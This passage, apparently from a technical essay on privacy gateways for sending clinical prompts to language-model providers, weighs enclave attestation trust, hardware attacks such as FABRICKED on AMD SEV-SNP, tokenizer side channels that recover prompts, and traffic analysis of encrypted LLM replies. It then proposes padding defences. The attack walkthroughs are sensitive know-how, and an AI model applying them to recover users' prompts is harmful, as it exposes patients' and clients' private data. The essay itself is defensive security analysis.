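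Verifiers can limit the damage by accepting only processors they know are in secure buildings. Several blockchain projects have begun to do this or to check a machine's location. The Ritual engineer's essay points out that Google's attestations for confidential virtual machines don't show that the machine belongs to Google, because anyone can download Google's published firmware and run it at home on a suitable processor. Intel has designed a way for a data centre's owner to sign a statement that a certain processor is in its custody, but according to the essay, the tools for it aren't available yet.

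AWS signs the attestations for Nitro Enclaves, so an outsider with a second-hand server can't imitate an enclave. According to the essay, though, Nitro doesn't protect against an Amazon employee with physical access to the machine.

An attacker doesn't need to steal an attestation key if the key's owner cooperates. Gloria Z notes that anyone who can certify an attestation key can produce valid reports for any program without having a chip. Bednar thinks Intel wouldn't help a small company like Venice or Phala cheat its customers, because discovery would destroy Intel's reputation. The Ritual engineer is more worried about governments. In 2023 the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to mention the demand. The essay speculates that orders to both a cloud company and a chip maker could together defeat an enclave. Bednar's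 argument should reassure a clinic worried about a dishonest gateway company, but it is less reassuring for a law firm whose client is in a dispute with a government.

A gateway without an enclave has no attestation key to steal, but this does little to protect prompts, because its operator can read them without a key.

### Attacks that need no physical access

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, broke AMD's SEV-SNP with software alone. An AMD server processor consists of several chips joined by a network called Infinity Fabric, which directs each memory request to the right place. Startup firmware from the motherboard's manufacturer sets some of the routes. AMD doesn't trust this firmware and relies on a small security processor to enforce the protection. The attack works as follows:

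1. Someone who controls the host, such as a cloud administrator, installs altered startup firmware.
2. The firmware changes the routes for devices such as network cards. These routes shouldn't affect ordinary memory, but the researchers found that the fabric checks them first.
3. The security processor tries to write a table that records who may use each part of memory. The altered routes send these writes elsewhere.
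4. The table in memory is now wrong, so the hypervisor can read and change the protected virtual machine's memory. It can also switch on debugging or forge an attestation report.

The researchers told AMD about the flaw in August 2025, and AMD acknowledged it and planned to issue an official vulnerability number. SEV-SNP is meant to stop adversaries that include the cloud administrator, so AMD can't dismiss this attack as out of scope, as it did the interposer attacks. Schlüter and colleagues also propose two remedies.

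Attackers can also observe what an enclave does without reading its memory. Hurst lists TDXRay, a 2026 attack that reconstructed users' prompts word for word from Intel TDX virtual machines. It exploited the tokenizer, the program that splits a prompt into tokens. *OTRO* (2026) explains why tokenizers are vulnerable. A tokenizer starts with single characters and repeatedly checks a table to find which neighbouring pieces to join. The table is encrypted, so the host can't read it, but the host can observe which addresses the tokenizer accesses. The same text always causes the same lookups, so an attacker can work out the text by repeating the process with a public copy of the tokenizer. *OTRO* proposes disguising the lookups with oblivious memory, a technique that hides which entry a program is reading.

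This is another reason to keep a gateway simple. AEGIS forwards a prompt without splitting it into tokens, so it gives the host no such trace, although the model server still has to tokenize the prompt. A gateway that runs a language model to find patients' names has to tokenize every note itself. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) adds that researchers haven't systematically studied what other parts of a language model, such as its stored attention keys and values, leak inside an enclave.

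Manufacturers exclude some of these attacks too. Researchers told AMD that a malicious hypervisor could learn about a protected virtual machine through features that divide cache and memory bandwidth between programs. In *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, AMD says these attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model. A clinic that wants protection from its cloud company therefore has to check which attacks the manufacturer excludes, as well as which it promises to stop.

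All of these attacks take more skill than copying an ordinary server's memory, so an enclave still makes snooping much harder for a curious employee. The side channels also exist on ordinary servers, where another customer's virtual machine may be able to use some of them.

### What encrypted packets reveal

Anyone who can watch the clinic's connection can see the size and timing of each packet, whether or not the gateway runs in an enclave. These details reveal more with language models, which usually send a reply a few words at a time. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) gives the example of four packets containing 6, 6, 3 and 2 characters. An earlier attack used trained decoders to turn such a sequence into likely text, in this case "Sure, there is a". Major providers have since begun to group tokens and add padding, which makes the text harder to recover,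 but an observer can still learn about its topic.

*Whisper Leak* (2025) tested whether an observer could recognise conversations about one topic, the legality of money laundering. The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about it and sent each to a model 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained a classifier on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets, using 80 versions of the question and keeping 20 for the test. For many models, the classifier could find 5% to 20% of the conversations about money laundering with no false alarms, even when unrelated conversations outnumbered them 10,000 to one. An observer who collects a lot of traffic could therefore identify some of the people who ask about a sensitive subject, but would miss most of them.

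*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) compared six broader categories of task, using prompts sent to the same model. Timing alone identified the category 55.4% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guesses among six equally common categories. Packet sizes added the most information beyond the other features, and accuracy fell by 8.3 percentage points without them. Changing the length of the prompt didn't hide the task, because the clues came from the reply.

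An AEGIS host sees more than this observer does. Xie and colleagues list what the host can learn about each exchange:

- the lengths of the request and the reply, and the sizes of the encrypted pieces;
- the timing of the request and the pace of the reply;
- the customer's gateway credential, the provider, its network address and the provider account;
- the number of tokens used;
- whether the exchange succeeded, and any retries.

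They state that without padding, AEGIS hides the content of a request but not its length or timing.

Padding a request adds little overhead. If the clinic's software rounds every request up to the next power of two, each request at most doubles in size. If sizes are spread evenly between one power of two and the next, total traffic grows by a third. To make a 400-byte repeat prescription look like a 6,000-byte psychiatric report, the software could pad both to 8 kilobytes. AEGIS's delay hardly changes below about 10 kilobytes, so the doctor wouldn't notice. The software can pad the JSON request with blank space outside the quoted text. The provider should ignore this space and not count it as tokens.

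Replies are harder to disguise. The enclave could collect the text and send the clinic a packet of fixed size every 200 milliseconds, which would delay each word by about 100 milliseconds on average. To hide the reply's length as well, it would have to keep sending packets for as long as the longest possible reply would take. If a letter takes 4 seconds and the longest reply takes 30, the enclave would send 7.5 times as many packets as the letter needs. The doctor could read the letter after 4 seconds, but the packets would continue for another 26.

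This still wouldn't hide the pattern from the host, which also carries the traffic between the enclave and the provider, so the provider would have to pad its replies too. The token counts would reveal a reply's length unless the enclave rounded them up before reporting them, and then the clinic would pay for tokens it hadn't used.

A gateway without an enclave can use the same padding, since padding needs no special hardware. Its operator can still read the prompts, but the clinic gets the same protection from someone watching the network. Either kind of gateway also sends many customers' requests from the same address, which can make it harder for an observer near the provider to tell whose request is whose. The observer may still be able to match the clinic's packets with those that leave the gateway a few milliseconds later, especially at night, when few other customers are sending requests.
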